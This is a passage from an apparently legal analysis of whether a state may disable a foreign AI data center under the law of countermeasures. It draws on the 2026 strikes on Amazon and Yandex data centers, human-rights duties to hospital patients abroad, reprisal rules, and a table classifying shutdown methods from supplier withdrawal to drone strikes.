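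Pobjie's account is more convincing on this point. She notes that an unopposed invasion is widely accepted as a use of force, even if it hurts nobody and damages nothing. If force always required damage, an army could avoid the ban by arriving in such numbers that the guards surrendered. The dispute may not matter much for countermeasures, since Buchan accepts that sending in a military system without causing harm may be an unlawful threat of force, which Article 50 also prohibits.

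### Does accidental damage count?

Agents who want only to interrupt a data center may end up wrecking part of it. For example, they might close the coolant valves, expecting the operator to turn off the machines. If the automatic shutdown then fails and 2,000 accelerators worth $60 million burn out, the result looks like sabotage.

Most writers on the subject think a state uses force only if it acts intentionally. Buchan distinguishes three things they may mean by this and argues against all three. The table applies his distinctions to three accidents.

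| What happens | If the state must intend to hit that target | If it must intend force against that state | If it must intend force against someone | If intention is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missile aimed at a barracks hits a data center in the same country | Not a breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A missile aimed at a data center lands in a neighbouring country | Not a breach | Not a breach | Breach | Breach |
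| Agents trying to pause the chips burn them out | Not a breach | Not a breach | Not a breach | Breach, if the damage is serious enough |

Supporters of an intention requirement often choose the second version, hostile intent against a particular state. They point out that the pre-Charter Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 condemned war as an instrument of national policy, and that states adopt policies deliberately. They also regard force as a type of intervention, which involves coercion, and it is hard to see how a state could coerce another unintentionally. Buchan replies that the Charter bans much more than the war covered by the Pact, and that a state can use force without trying to coerce anyone. He accepts that a threat requires intention, but argues that a threat and a use of force are separate even though the same article bans both.

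Past accidents offer some support for requiring intent. In October 1968, Swiss artillery mistakenly fired five shells into Liechtenstein during an exercise, and neither country treated it as a breach of Article 2(4). Pobjie concludes that governments usually do not treat mistakes as violations and that the state must at least intend the action, but she finds no clear answer on whether it must also intend the harm. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie opposed an intention requirement because it would create loopholes. For example, a government caught sabotaging a data center could claim that its agents had meant to do less harm.

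The agents in the coolant operation deliberately entered the host state and interfered with the equipment, whereas the gunners in the Swiss accident did not mean to fire into Liechtenstein. Corten would ask whether the state knowingly defied another state or its infrastructure, and the agents' government plainly did. Some writers also treat a result as intended if the planners were virtually certain that it would follow. On that view, if engineers had warned that the chips would almost certainly burn, the government could not call the fire an accident. Even if the fire was an accident, that would only help the government argue that it had not used force. The raid would still violate sovereignty, and the $60 million loss would count in assessing whether a countermeasure was proportionate.

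### The strikes on Amazon

The wars of 2026 provide examples of what physical attacks do to data centers. On 1 March, Iran attacked Amazon Web Services cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon's service notice that objects had hit a data center and caused sparks and fire. Firefighters turned off power to the building and its generators while they fought the fire.

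Reports disagree on how many sites Iran hit. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there (Bloomberg Law, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, counts all three as hit, and DW reports that Iran fired at all three. Amazon's account is the most reliable on the physical facts because the company had access to the sites. The difference could matter legally if intention matters, since a nearby explosion may damage a building that nobody targeted.

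Abuwasel lists structural damage, fire, power loss, and water damage from fire suppression systems. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, each with one or more data centers, so that customers can switch to another zone if one fails. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, so backup capacity within the region was not enough. Three large Emirati banks, two payment platforms, the data company Snowflake, and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages.

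Recovery took far longer than the early notices suggested. On 2 March, Amazon expected to need at least a day to restore power in Bahrain, according to a copy of its log in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Nearly two months later, 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted and Amazon had suspended billing there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. In late July, Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain data center with missiles. UDN's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, citing CNN, described this as the second attack on the site and said Iran or the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region.

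In September, Amazon announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only in the affected part of its network. Mint and the Associated Press report that the notice concerned two facilities, while the copy on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* lists a single availability zone in the Emirates. Both could be right, since one zone can contain several buildings. Amazon also said that most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach. Customers without a copy elsewhere may have lost their data permanently.

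The long recovery makes bombing a data center hard to reverse, which is a problem for a state considering it as a countermeasure. Fire, water and the loss of power can turn a short attack into months of disruption, and the attacker cannot restore what it has destroyed once the host state complies.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine. The Associated Press dates the attacks to 8 October in Sasovo, 9 October in Kaluga and 11 October in Vladimir. Ukraine then struck a data center of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, in Balakovo on 14 October, and a St. Petersburg data center serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. Payments, online orders and taxi bookings failed, and some arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Yandex had run drills for the loss of one of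 its six data centers but was not ready to lose three in four days.

The extent of the damage is disputed. Yandex said it had restored most key cloud services within days by using other data centers, but did not say how much equipment it had lost. Satellite images indicated serious damage. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, doubted that much had survived, because soot harms electronics, and was not sure that Yandex could repair the sites. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026) that nobody knew the extent of the damage, but he inferred that it was considerable because two of the centers were still offline. A senior Sberbank executive said the attack on its site had not affected operations.

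These accounts may describe different losses. Yandex can move email and payments to other buildings quickly and still lose the machines it needs to develop AI. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, including one that ranked 19th in the world, and sanctions make their American chips hard to replace. Without an inspection of the sites, the claim that Russia's AI development has fallen far behind is only a forecast. The strikes count as force whichever account is right, because the damage to the buildings is enough.

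On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed a data center in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one in twenty customers suffered, according to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* The company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. A state can therefore destroy a data center without stopping the software that was running in it. The attack would count as serious under a test based on property damage, but as much less serious under one based on lost services.

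### How the attackers justified themselves

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March attacks and said the data centers supported American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state media added that the American military was using AI systems hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. It is not publicly known whether the buildings Iran hit were used for any of that work. In *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, the Iranian news agency Mehr News called attacks on data centers that supported American operations legitimate, though it accepted that military importance does not make every data center a lawful target.

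Russia's defence ministry made a similar claim about the Ukrainian data centers it attacked in late September, saying they processed and passed on intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine struck Russian sites to disrupt military planning and communications, according to mitk.am. But an unnamed senior official familiar with the operation said Ukraine also wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game. That sounds like retaliation, and Mint uses the same word. An anonymous remark is weak evidence of Ukraine's legal position, though, and the official did not claim a right to take forcible countermeasures.

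All these military explanations come from the law of armed conflict. Kubo Mačák, a specialist quoted by mitk.am, says that a data center is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence or running military AI tools could meet the first condition. The wartime justification is also contested, since Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought the strikes on Russian data centers probably broke humanitarian law.

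In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the United States Navy cut telegraph cables owned by a British company. A tribunal refused the company compensation in 1923 because the cables had carried Spanish official messages and cutting them was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel expects cloud companies to have as little success if they sue the states that attacked them.

A data center's military use may make it a lawful target in a war, but it does not give a state the right to start a war or attack the host country. Iran's description of Amazon's sites therefore does not settle whether Iran had any right to use force on Emirati or Bahraini territory. In the hypothetical case there is no war, so the acting state could not justify a strike by showing that the host state's army rents some of the accelerators.

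## Which human-rights and humanitarian obligations bind a state that stays below force?

A government that disables a data center without using force must still comply with the rest of Article 50. Clause (b) preserves its duties to protect fundamental human rights, and clause (c) preserves the humanitarian rules that prohibit reprisals. Both clauses matter in the invented case mainly because of the hospital records system. Clause (b) applies in peacetime, but governments disagree about whether a state owes human-rights duties to patients in another country whom it affects only through a network. Clause (c) has little effect unless the two states are in an armed conflict.

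### Which rights are "fundamental"?

The International Law Commission did not define "fundamental" human rights. Its commentary cites the Naulilaa arbitrators, who said that the requirements of humanity limit reprisals. It also cites a 1934 resolution of the Institut de droit international, a society of international lawyers, against harsh measures that offend the public conscience. It then mentions the rights that governments may not suspend under human-rights treaties, even in wartime or another public emergency.

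The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, lets a government suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. It does not let a government suspend the rights that lawyers call non-derogable, which include the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and freedom of thought.

The category of "fundamental" human rights does not match the non-derogable rights well. The Covenant's non-derogable list includes the right not to be imprisoned merely for failing to fulfil a contract, which few people would rank above access to food. The companion treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, has no emergency clause, so it does not classify the rights to health and food as derogable or non-derogable. The commentary nevertheless discusses those rights, which suggests that the Commission meant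 "fundamental" to cover more than the non-derogable rights.

The difference could matter for the hospital. If only non-derogable rights count, a shutdown that postpones knee operations probably does not breach clause (b), but one that endangers lives might. If the right to health also counts, the postponed operations are relevant too.

Even rights that are not fundamental can limit countermeasures, because third states can still complain if a measure infringes their own rights. The International Law Commission pointed out that states do not owe human-rights obligations to one other state alone. A government that violated a human-rights treaty while disabling the data center would therefore have to answer to the treaty's other parties, whichever right it had violated.

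### Lessons from economic sanctions

The commentary's most practical guidance comes from the law on sanctions. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the economic and social covenant, issued *General Comment No. 8* in 1997, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iraq, Haiti, the former Yugoslavia and several other countries that decade. The Committee addressed sanctions by individual states as well as those of the Security Council. It distinguished between putting pressure on a country's leaders and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people.

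The Committee found that sanctions often disrupted supplies of food, medicine and clean water and interfered with basic health care and schooling. Exemptions for humanitarian goods had not solved the problem. They did not cover repairs to water systems, for example, and aid agencies struggled to get approval even for exempt supplies. A government that promised to exempt the hospital from a shutdown could make a similar mistake if it left the hospital's servers running but cut off the network they depend on.

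In the Committee's view, those who impose sanctions must take the population's rights into account when designing them, monitor their effects for as long as they last, and respond if vulnerable groups suffer disproportionately. A state that disables the data center would therefore have to find out who uses the site before disabling any of it, keep a way to learn that a hospital ward is in trouble, and be able to turn machines back on. A program that disables the site and then deletes its own controls would fail the last requirement.

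The Committee's general comments are not binding, and a government could object that all effective pressure hurts somebody. The Committee anticipated this objection and cited a UN study that found governments could reduce the suffering of children without sacrificing the aim of the sanctions. That answer works well for the data center if the dangerous AI system and the hospital records run on separate machines, since leaving the records available would not help the AI system, but less well if the AI system can move onto the hospital's machines, because sparing them might then defeat the operation.

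The Commission also drew on two rules about survival. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. The Commission used this ban as an analogy, so the ban does not by itself govern a peacetime shutdown. Both UN covenants provide that a people may not be deprived of its own means of subsistence. Losing access to medical records would not have that effect. The argument would be stronger if the same site ran the software that distributes a region's food or controls its drinking water, and nobody could do the work by hand.

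These rules partly replace the clause on extreme economic coercion that the International Law Commission dropped. A July 2001 draft of the Commission's commentary said that political or economic coercion could fall under the other clauses of Article 50(1). The final version omits that sentence, but its discussion of sanctions leads to much the same result. Cutting off a data center's supply of chips would not normally threaten anyone's basic rights, but cutting off its electricity could if a hospital depended on it.

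### Does a state owe human-rights duties to people abroad?

Clause (b) preserves existing human-rights duties but does not create new ones. If the acting state owes no such duties to patients in the host state, the clause does not protect them from a remote shutdown. Governments, courts and UN experts have taken at least three positions on whether a state owes human-rights duties to people in another state.

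| When a state owes duties under human-rights treaties | Patients affected by a remote shutdown |
|---|---|
| Only to people who are both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction | No duty |
| Also to people abroad if it controls the territory or the person | Probably no duty |
| Also to people abroad if it controls their enjoyment of the right to life | A duty, if the effect on their lives is direct and reasonably foreseeable |

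Each party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights undertakes to protect individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The first position, which the United States has argued since 1995, is that a person must meet both conditions. An internal U.S. State Department memo (2014), which became public in March 2014, acknowledged that the International Court of Justice, the UN Human Rights Committee and several close American allies had questioned this interpretation. The United States told the Committee later that month that its position had not changed.

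The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors that covenant, reads the two conditions as alternatives. In López Burgos v. Uruguay, which concerned a man whom Uruguayan agents had seized in Argentina, the Committee thought it unconscionable that a state could commit violations abroad that it could not commit at home (quoted in Amnesty International 2021). The Committee later said that states must respect the rights of anyone within their "power or effective control". Amnesty counts at least thirteen other instances in which the Committee applied the covenant outside a state's territory. But the agents in López Burgos had physically captured their victim, whereas an intelligence officer who pauses a server has no comparable control over a patient whose care depends on it.

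The UN Human Rights Committee (2019) went further in its General Comment No. 36 on the right to life. It said that a state has duties to everyone whose enjoyment of that right is under its power or effective control, including people abroad whose right to life its activities affect "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) explains that the test is now whether the state controls a person's ability to enjoy the right, rather than whether it controls the person. A state could therefore owe a duty to an intensive-care patient whom none of its officials has met.

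The UN Human Rights Committee had little earlier authority for that wording. At a 2017 drafting session, Committee member Yuval Shany acknowledged that a document cited in support did not contain the phrase "direct, significant and foreseeable manner", according to the meeting record. The phrase appeared elsewhere only in another paragraph of the same draft. The final version dropped "significant", so it set no separate minimum for the size of the effect.

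The law on economic and social rights is developing in a similar way. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights cites UN guiding principles on extreme poverty, under which states should avoid conduct that creates a foreseeable risk to the rights of people living in poverty beyond their borders, and should assess the effects of their policies abroad. The governments on the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles, which gives them more political weight than a statement by experts alone, but they are not a treaty. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which the United States has never ratified, is also easier to apply abroad because it has no clause limiting it to a state's territory or jurisdiction.

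The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In Duarte Agostinho in 2024, it rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against more than thirty other governments over greenhouse gas emissions, holding that a state does not owe duties to people abroad merely because it can affect their interests. That reasoning would make it hard for a foreign patient to sue over a remote shutdown. In Wieder and Guarnieri in 2023, however, the Court let two people living outside the United Kingdom complain that British agencies had intercepted their messages, because the interference with their privacy took place in Britain. The patient's lawyers could argue that the officer who sent the command was also in the acting state, but the loss of medical care would happen in the host state.

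The Tallinn Manual 2.0 records the same disagreement among specialists in cyber operations. Most of its experts thought that a state must physically control the territory or the person before it has human-rights duties abroad, while a few thought that control over the enjoyment of the right was enough. Governments often affirm that people have the same rights online as offline, but that does not settle whether a state owes those rights to someone in another country.

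The Human Rights Committee's newer test makes more sense for remote operations. It would be odd if a state breached the right to life by sending an agent to unplug a ventilator but owed the patient nothing if it shut the ventilator off over the internet. However, too few states have accepted the test for it to be settled law, and the United States objected to it while the Committee was still drafting. The International Law Commission's use of the general comment on sanctions gives the wider view some support, because that comment is mostly about people in the target country. But the Commission did not explain how a state comes to owe those people a duty.

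Even if the acting state has no human-rights duties to the patients, a court still counts harm to the hospital when it decides whether the countermeasure was proportionate. Proportionality weighs this harm against the host state's breach, whereas clause (b) does not allow a state to justify violating fundamental rights by the seriousness of the wrong it suffered.

### What happens to patients when hospital computers fail?

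On 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that day that some of its member hospitals noticed almost nothing, while others had to delay or cancel procedures or send patients elsewhere. Outages at local emergency call centers also affected some hospitals. Affected hospitals switched to the backup procedures they keep for computer failures.

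Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) later measured the disruption in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, a cross-sectional study, which records conditions across many places at one point in time. Of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) had network disruptions that coincided with the update. The researchers classified 239 (21.8%) of the nearly 1,100 internet-based services they examined as directly related to patient care.

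These figures count hospitals and services, not injured patients. The disruptions happened at the same time as the faulty update, which is strong circumstantial evidence but does not prove that the update caused every one. The paper concludes only that failures on this scale "may" harm patient care.

The study's most useful finding for the invented case is how many patient-care services an outage can affect when nobody intended to harm a hospital. CrowdStrike was fixing its own product, and the acting state would be trying to stop an AI system. An outage of the regional records system could be worse in one respect, because all the hospitals that share it would lose their records together. In the CrowdStrike outage, two thirds of the hospitals studied had no measured disruption and might have been able to take patients from the others.

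Deliberate attacks provide more direct evidence of harm. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 published studies from 13 countries and identified 132 distinct harms to patients. They found another 184 in Reddit posts. One group at particular risk was people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, for whom a delay of minutes or hours can be decisive. The other was people with cancer or diabetes, who can deteriorate quickly without treatment that depends on computers.

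The review links fetal deaths to the loss of monitoring connections, and Reddit users described electronic doors that kept staff from reaching patients who needed life-saving treatment. An official choosing which servers to spare might protect the medical records but overlook less obvious systems, such as the one that opens the doors.

The total of 316 harms includes disruptions that Straw and colleagues' clinicians considered a risk to safety, so it is not a count of injured people. The researchers did not pool the results statistically because the studies measured such different things. Reddit posts are also less reliable than hospital records, although the researchers note that staff may be discouraged from reporting problems through official channels. The review therefore gives good evidence of how patients can be harmed, but not of how likely a given shutdown is to kill someone.

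Individual deaths can be hard to attribute to a computer failure. The review mentions a woman in Germany whose death news outlets blamed on delays caused by a cyberattack. Prosecutors later dropped their homicide investigation because they could not show that the delay had killed her. The review also reports that a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, led to 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. Both cases took a long investigation after the attack, but a government planning a shutdown has to judge the risk beforehand.

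A shutdown that delays treatment for a stroke could therefore affect the right to life, and one that interrupts cancer treatment for weeks could affect the right to health as well. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's test, a state that knew a hospital used the site would struggle to call these effects unforeseeable. But the covenant prohibits only the "arbitrary" taking of life, and the Committee accepts that a public emergency may be relevant to whether an act was arbitrary. A state that paused an AI system to prevent many deaths, and took every reasonable step to protect the hospital, would have a much better defence than one that never checked who used the site.

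The acting state would not escape these duties by claiming self-defence instead. According to the International Law Commission (2001), self-defence can excuse breaches of some obligations, but not breaches of humanitarian law or non-derogable human rights.

### Who is protected from reprisals in wartime?

Clause (c) concerns belligerent reprisals, acts that would normally violate the laws of war but that a state commits to make its enemy obey those laws. Armies once regarded them as a legitimate means of enforcement. But reprisals usually punish people who had nothing to do with the original violation, such as prisoners or civilians. Modern treaties therefore protect certain people and objects from reprisals even if the enemy broke the law first.

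The International Law Commission modelled the clause on Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That provision prevents a state from suspending a treaty's humanitarian protections in response to another party's serious breach. Governments added it at the 1969 conference by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

| Treaty | Protected from reprisals |
|---|---|
| First Geneva Convention (1949) | Wounded and sick soldiers, and military medical staff, buildings and equipment |
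| Second Geneva Convention (1949) | Wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of forces at sea, and the ships and staff caring for them |
| Third Geneva Convention (1949) | Prisoners of war |
| Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) | Civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power, and their property |
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Also civilians in general, civilian objects, civilian medical services, cultural sites, essential food and water supplies, the environment, and dams and nuclear power stations |

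Every state has accepted the four Geneva Conventions, so their bans on reprisals bind every state. The wider bans in Additional Protocol I are more controversial, but they are the most relevant to a remote operation because civilians in the host state's own territory are not under the acting state's control.

The United States never joined the Protocol. In 1987 its officials criticised the ban on reprisals against civilians, arguing that it would remove a deterrent to attacks on American civilians. Israel and India are not parties either. The United Kingdom joined in 1998 but reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the Protocol would otherwise prohibit. It would do so only to make the enemy stop, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Germany and Italy declared more vaguely that they would react to serious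 and systematic violations with all means international law allows.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2000 that customary law prohibits reprisals against civilians, a rule that would bind even states that never joined the Protocol. In 2005, a major Red Cross study of customary law found a trend towards prohibiting reprisal attacks on civilians during the fighting, but not yet a settled rule, because of positions like the British and American ones.

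None of these rules applies to the acting state while it is at peace with the host state. A remote pause that is clearly not force will not normally start an armed conflict, so clause (c) would add nothing to the patients' protection. The rules would apply if the two states were already fighting, or if the operation were destructive enough to start a conflict. Human-rights law would still apply then, since the UN Human Rights Committee considers the right to life and the laws of war complementary. Lethal force that complies with the laws of war is generally not an arbitrary deprivation of life, but targeting civilians violates both the laws of war and the right to life.

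Clause (c) also covers only deliberate reprisals. If the two states are at war and the acting state freezes the hospital's records to make the host state stop mistreating prisoners, that is a reprisal against a medical service. If the acting state instead disables a military AI system in the same building and the records fail as a side effect, it has not carried out a reprisal, but it must still comply with the ordinary rules on precautions and on excessive harm to civilians.

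### Are hospital records an "object"?

Additional Protocol I protects "civilian objects" from attacks and reprisals. A hospital's servers are objects, but lawyers disagree about whether the records stored on them are too. If data is not an object, an army could delete a civilian database without damaging the machines and not breach that protection.

Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts took this view. They relied on the ordinary meaning of "object" and on an older Red Cross commentary that described objects as visible and tangible. Israel and Denmark have taken similar positions. On this view, deleting data can still count as an attack if it stops a machine from working or foreseeably injures someone, but losing the information is not enough by itself.

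Critics of the older definition argue that it made sense only when records were on paper. Burning a hospital's paper files would destroy civilian objects, so it seems arbitrary to leave the same files unprotected once they are scanned. The Red Cross made this argument in a 2019 position paper and warned that excluding essential civilian data would leave a serious gap in civilian protection. France treats civilian content data as protected, and Costa Rica said in 2023 that civilian data is a civilian object.

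The dispute over whether data is an object matters less for hospitals than for a data center's other tenants. In the Red Cross's view, the duty to respect and protect medical services extends to their data, and the Tallinn experts agreed that it covers data integral to running a medical unit. An army that wiped patient records could therefore violate that duty even if a court decided that data is not an object. Files belonging to a bank or university in the same building would have no comparable protection, and neither would the AI company's model weights, which are also data. If data is an object, the weights of an ordinary commercial model are presumably civilian objects, though the weights of a model that helps an army choose targets might be a lawful military target.

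### How to protect the hospital

In the hypothetical case, the states are at peace, so clause (b) is the relevant one. The records system uses 5% of the site's capacity. If the acting state pauses the other 95% and the records remain available, it is unlikely to violate any patient's fundamental rights, whichever view of its duties abroad is correct.

Separating the hospital is harder than one would expect from the 5% figure. Its software may depend on storage, login services or network switches elsewhere in the building, so doctors might be unable to open records even while the accelerators keep running. The acting state would first have to identify those connections, perhaps by studying the system for weeks. It could test them by pausing a small part of the site, but it should be able to restore service quickly if the test goes wrong. If it cannot tell which machines the hospital needs,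 it has a strong reason not to pause the whole site.

A temporary shutdown can permanently harm a patient even if it leaves the chips undamaged. If the acting state pauses the site for an hour, the operator can restart every accelerator afterwards, but someone who had a stroke during that hour and whose treatment relied on the site may have lost the chance of effective care. Under the law of countermeasures, the test is whether the acting state can resume its obligations afterwards, and a government might easily meet it despite the harm to the patient.

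A warning would give hospital staff time to print medication lists, postpone operations that can wait, arrange for ambulances to go elsewhere and copy the records to another site. However, it would also give the AI company time to move or copy the dangerous system. The acting state might reduce that risk by warning the hospital that an outage is likely without revealing how or exactly when it will happen, although the hospital would probably tell its cloud provider.

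Warning the hospital also has a legal drawback. If a patient later died, the warning would prove that the acting state foresaw the harm, which would satisfy one part of the Human Rights Committee's test. Silence would not be safer, because a state that knew about the hospital could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. A warning would also help to show that the state had tried to avoid deaths, but only if it gave the hospital enough time to act. Ten minutes might be enough to postpone surgery, but not to move a region's medical records.

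The host state also has duties. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that a country under sanctions must still do everything it can to protect its people, including by negotiating with other states. If the host government received two weeks' notice and stopped the hospital from moving its records, it would share the blame for the consequences. But the Committee also insists that people do not forfeit their basic rights because of what their leaders have done, so the government's obstruction would not entitle the acting state to cut off the patients. The acting state would have to leave the hospital's machines running, find another way to keep the records available, or choose a different method of stopping the AI system.

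## How would particular ways of disabling an AI data center be classified?

The acting state in the invented case could stop the AI system in at least nine ways, from ordering a supplier to withdraw its services to striking the building with a drone. The table lists predictions of how governments would classify each method under three tests. The physical-damage test requires damage, injury or death. The loss-of-functionality test also covers operations that stop critical infrastructure or essential services without breaking anything. The severe-harm test also covers very serious harm to a country's economy or society. Governments that use a wider test still count physical damage as force, so any method that meets the physical-damage test meets all three.

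We assume in the table that the network block lasts a day, the pause lasts a week, and both affect the hospital. The last column concerns Article 50(1)(b), which protects fundamental human rights. There we also assume that the acting state owes duties to patients abroad, which governments dispute.

| Method | Physical-damage test | Loss-of-functionality test | Severe-harm test | Does the hospital raise an Article 50(1)(b) problem? |
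|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier withdraws service on its government's order | Not force | Not force | Almost certainly not force | Only if the hospital loses something it cannot replace in time |
| Network links are blocked | Not force | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if doctors cannot reach the records |
| Computing is paused and can be resumed | Not force | Possible if the records stop, otherwise unlikely | Doubtful | Yes, unless the records keep running |
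| Model weights are deleted | Not force | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless vital services depend on the model | Probably not, if the hospital does not use the model |
| Chips are left permanently unusable | Probably force | Probably force | Probably force | Yes, if the hospital's chips are among them |
| Equipment is damaged through its cooling or power | Force, if the damage is serious | The same | The same | Yes, if the hospital's machines fail too |
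| Grid power is cut to the site and its neighbors | Probably force if it causes deaths, otherwise not | Possible, and likely if essential services fail for days | Possible if the blackout is long or wide | Yes, and for other patients nearby |
| Agents sabotage the site | Probably force, unless the damage is trivial | The same | The same | Depends on which machines they damage |
| A drone strikes the site | Force | Force | Force | Yes, and people in the building may die |

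### The easier cases

The legally safest method is for a supplier to withdraw its services. The acting state might order a company under its jurisdiction to stop sending spare parts and software updates, which would gradually make the site harder to run. Governments have generally treated trade restrictions as pressure rather than force. Denmark, as quoted in Lieber Institute's *The Evolving Interpretation of the Use of Force in Cyber Operations* (2024), does not rule out that economic coercion could be force if it disrupts a state's financial system, but losing one modest data center would hardly do that. If the acting state has no legal obligation to allow the service, withdrawing it is retorsion and needs no legal justification.

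The classification changes if the supplier uses its access to switch off machines the operator already owns. The acting state would be responsible because it ordered the shutdown, and lawyers would treat it like any other remote pause.

Blocking the network stops the AI system from reaching the computers it is damaging, while every machine in the building keeps running. Article 41 of the UN Charter gives some support for treating this as less than force, because it lists the interruption of telegraph, radio and other communications among the measures short of armed force that the Security Council may order. However, cutting a government's own links with a country is different from disabling links inside that country. The effect on the hospital also weakens the case, because a doctor who cannot reach the records is no better off than if the server had stopped.

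A pause goes further, since the acting state interferes with the computers themselves. It is still the best candidate for a countermeasure, because the operator can resume work once the host state complies. Under the loss-of-functionality test, pausing the 47,500 accelerators that do not serve the hospital for a week would probably not be a use of force, but cutting off access to a region's medical records for that long might be.

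Damaging equipment through its cooling or power supply is much easier to classify, because burnt-out hardware is physical damage whatever caused it. The effects may also reach many people unconnected to the dispute. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that a 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. Sabotage by agents is classified the same way unless the damage is trivial, and a drone strike is a use of force under every interpretation.

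### Deleted model weights

Deleting the weights leaves every chip in working order, and the operator can load another model the same day, so the operation is not force under the physical-damage test. Under the loss-of-functionality test, the answer depends on whether the test is applied to the data center or to the AI system. The data center still works almost entirely, but the AI system no longer works at all, and a lawyer could argue that a model without its weights is as useless as a burnt-out chip.

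The dispute over whether data is an object under the law of war helps only a little here. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, still divides governments' positions into restrictive and expansive interpretations, and a government can hold that data is protected in wartime without accepting that deleting it in peacetime is a use of force.

The harm depends mainly on whether the developer has a backup. If it keeps a copy elsewhere, it may lose only the hours needed to restore the files. If it has no copy and training a replacement takes the whole site three months, the lost computing is worth about $75 million, at the earlier estimate of $25 million a month. That is a large loss for a company but not for a national economy, so the deletion would probably not count as force even under the severe-harm test. It could count if a country's banks or emergency services relied on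 that model and had no replacement.

Deletion is therefore probably below the threshold for force, but it makes a poor countermeasure. The acting state cannot undo it when the host state complies if no copy survives, and deletion may not stop the harm if one does. The acting state would have a better argument if it kept the files and could return them, although it would then have taken a private company's most valuable property. It should also check whether the hospital uses the model, for example to read scans, because deleting it could then endanger patients even if their records remain available.

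### Chips worth $1.5 billion

Suppose the acting state permanently disables all 50,000 accelerators without leaving a visible mark on any of them. A government that took the physical-damage test literally could argue that nothing has been damaged, that the loss is financial, and that the Charter's drafters refused to extend the ban on force to economic pressure.

This argument is weak because the operator has lost the equipment itself. Freezing a bank account denies the owner the use of money that still exists and can be released later. An accelerator that will never work again has to be replaced, just as it would after a fire. If the operator's supplier can deliver 5,000 accelerators a month, replacing all of them takes ten months. Australia's example of the destroyed military servers also involved a delay of this kind.

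An operation is best classified by whether the data center's operator can restore the chips without replacing them. If technicians can get them working again by reinstalling software, the operation resembles a long pause, even if the work takes a week. If they have to replace the hardware, most governments would probably call the operation force, because the practical effect is the same as physical destruction. Italy's doubts about treating loss of functionality as force, quoted by CCDCOE, concern operations that *merely* cause it, and "merely" is much harder to apply when the equipment can't be repaired.

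Sparing the hospital would not change this classification, because the other 47,500 accelerators are worth $1.425 billion. Even if a court decided that the operation was not a use of force, the state would have to explain why it chose an irreversible method when it could have paused the same chips.

### A power cut with foreseeable deaths

In CCDCOE's power-grid exercise, tens of thousands of homes lose electricity, many for days. Technicians must restart the network by hand, and the government hands out generators. Because nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, the analysis finds it doubtful that the blackout is a use of force. It also notes that deaths are reasonably foreseeable when an operation cuts power to hospitals.

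A similar power cut in the invented case would also cut electricity to the data center's neighbors. Suppose the substation supplies 100 MW to the site and another 60 MW to the surrounding district, enough for 60,000 homes at 1 kilowatt each. The acting state wants to stop at most 95 MW of computing. The other 65 MW, about 41% of the electricity it would cut off, supplies the hospital records and people with no connection to the AI system.

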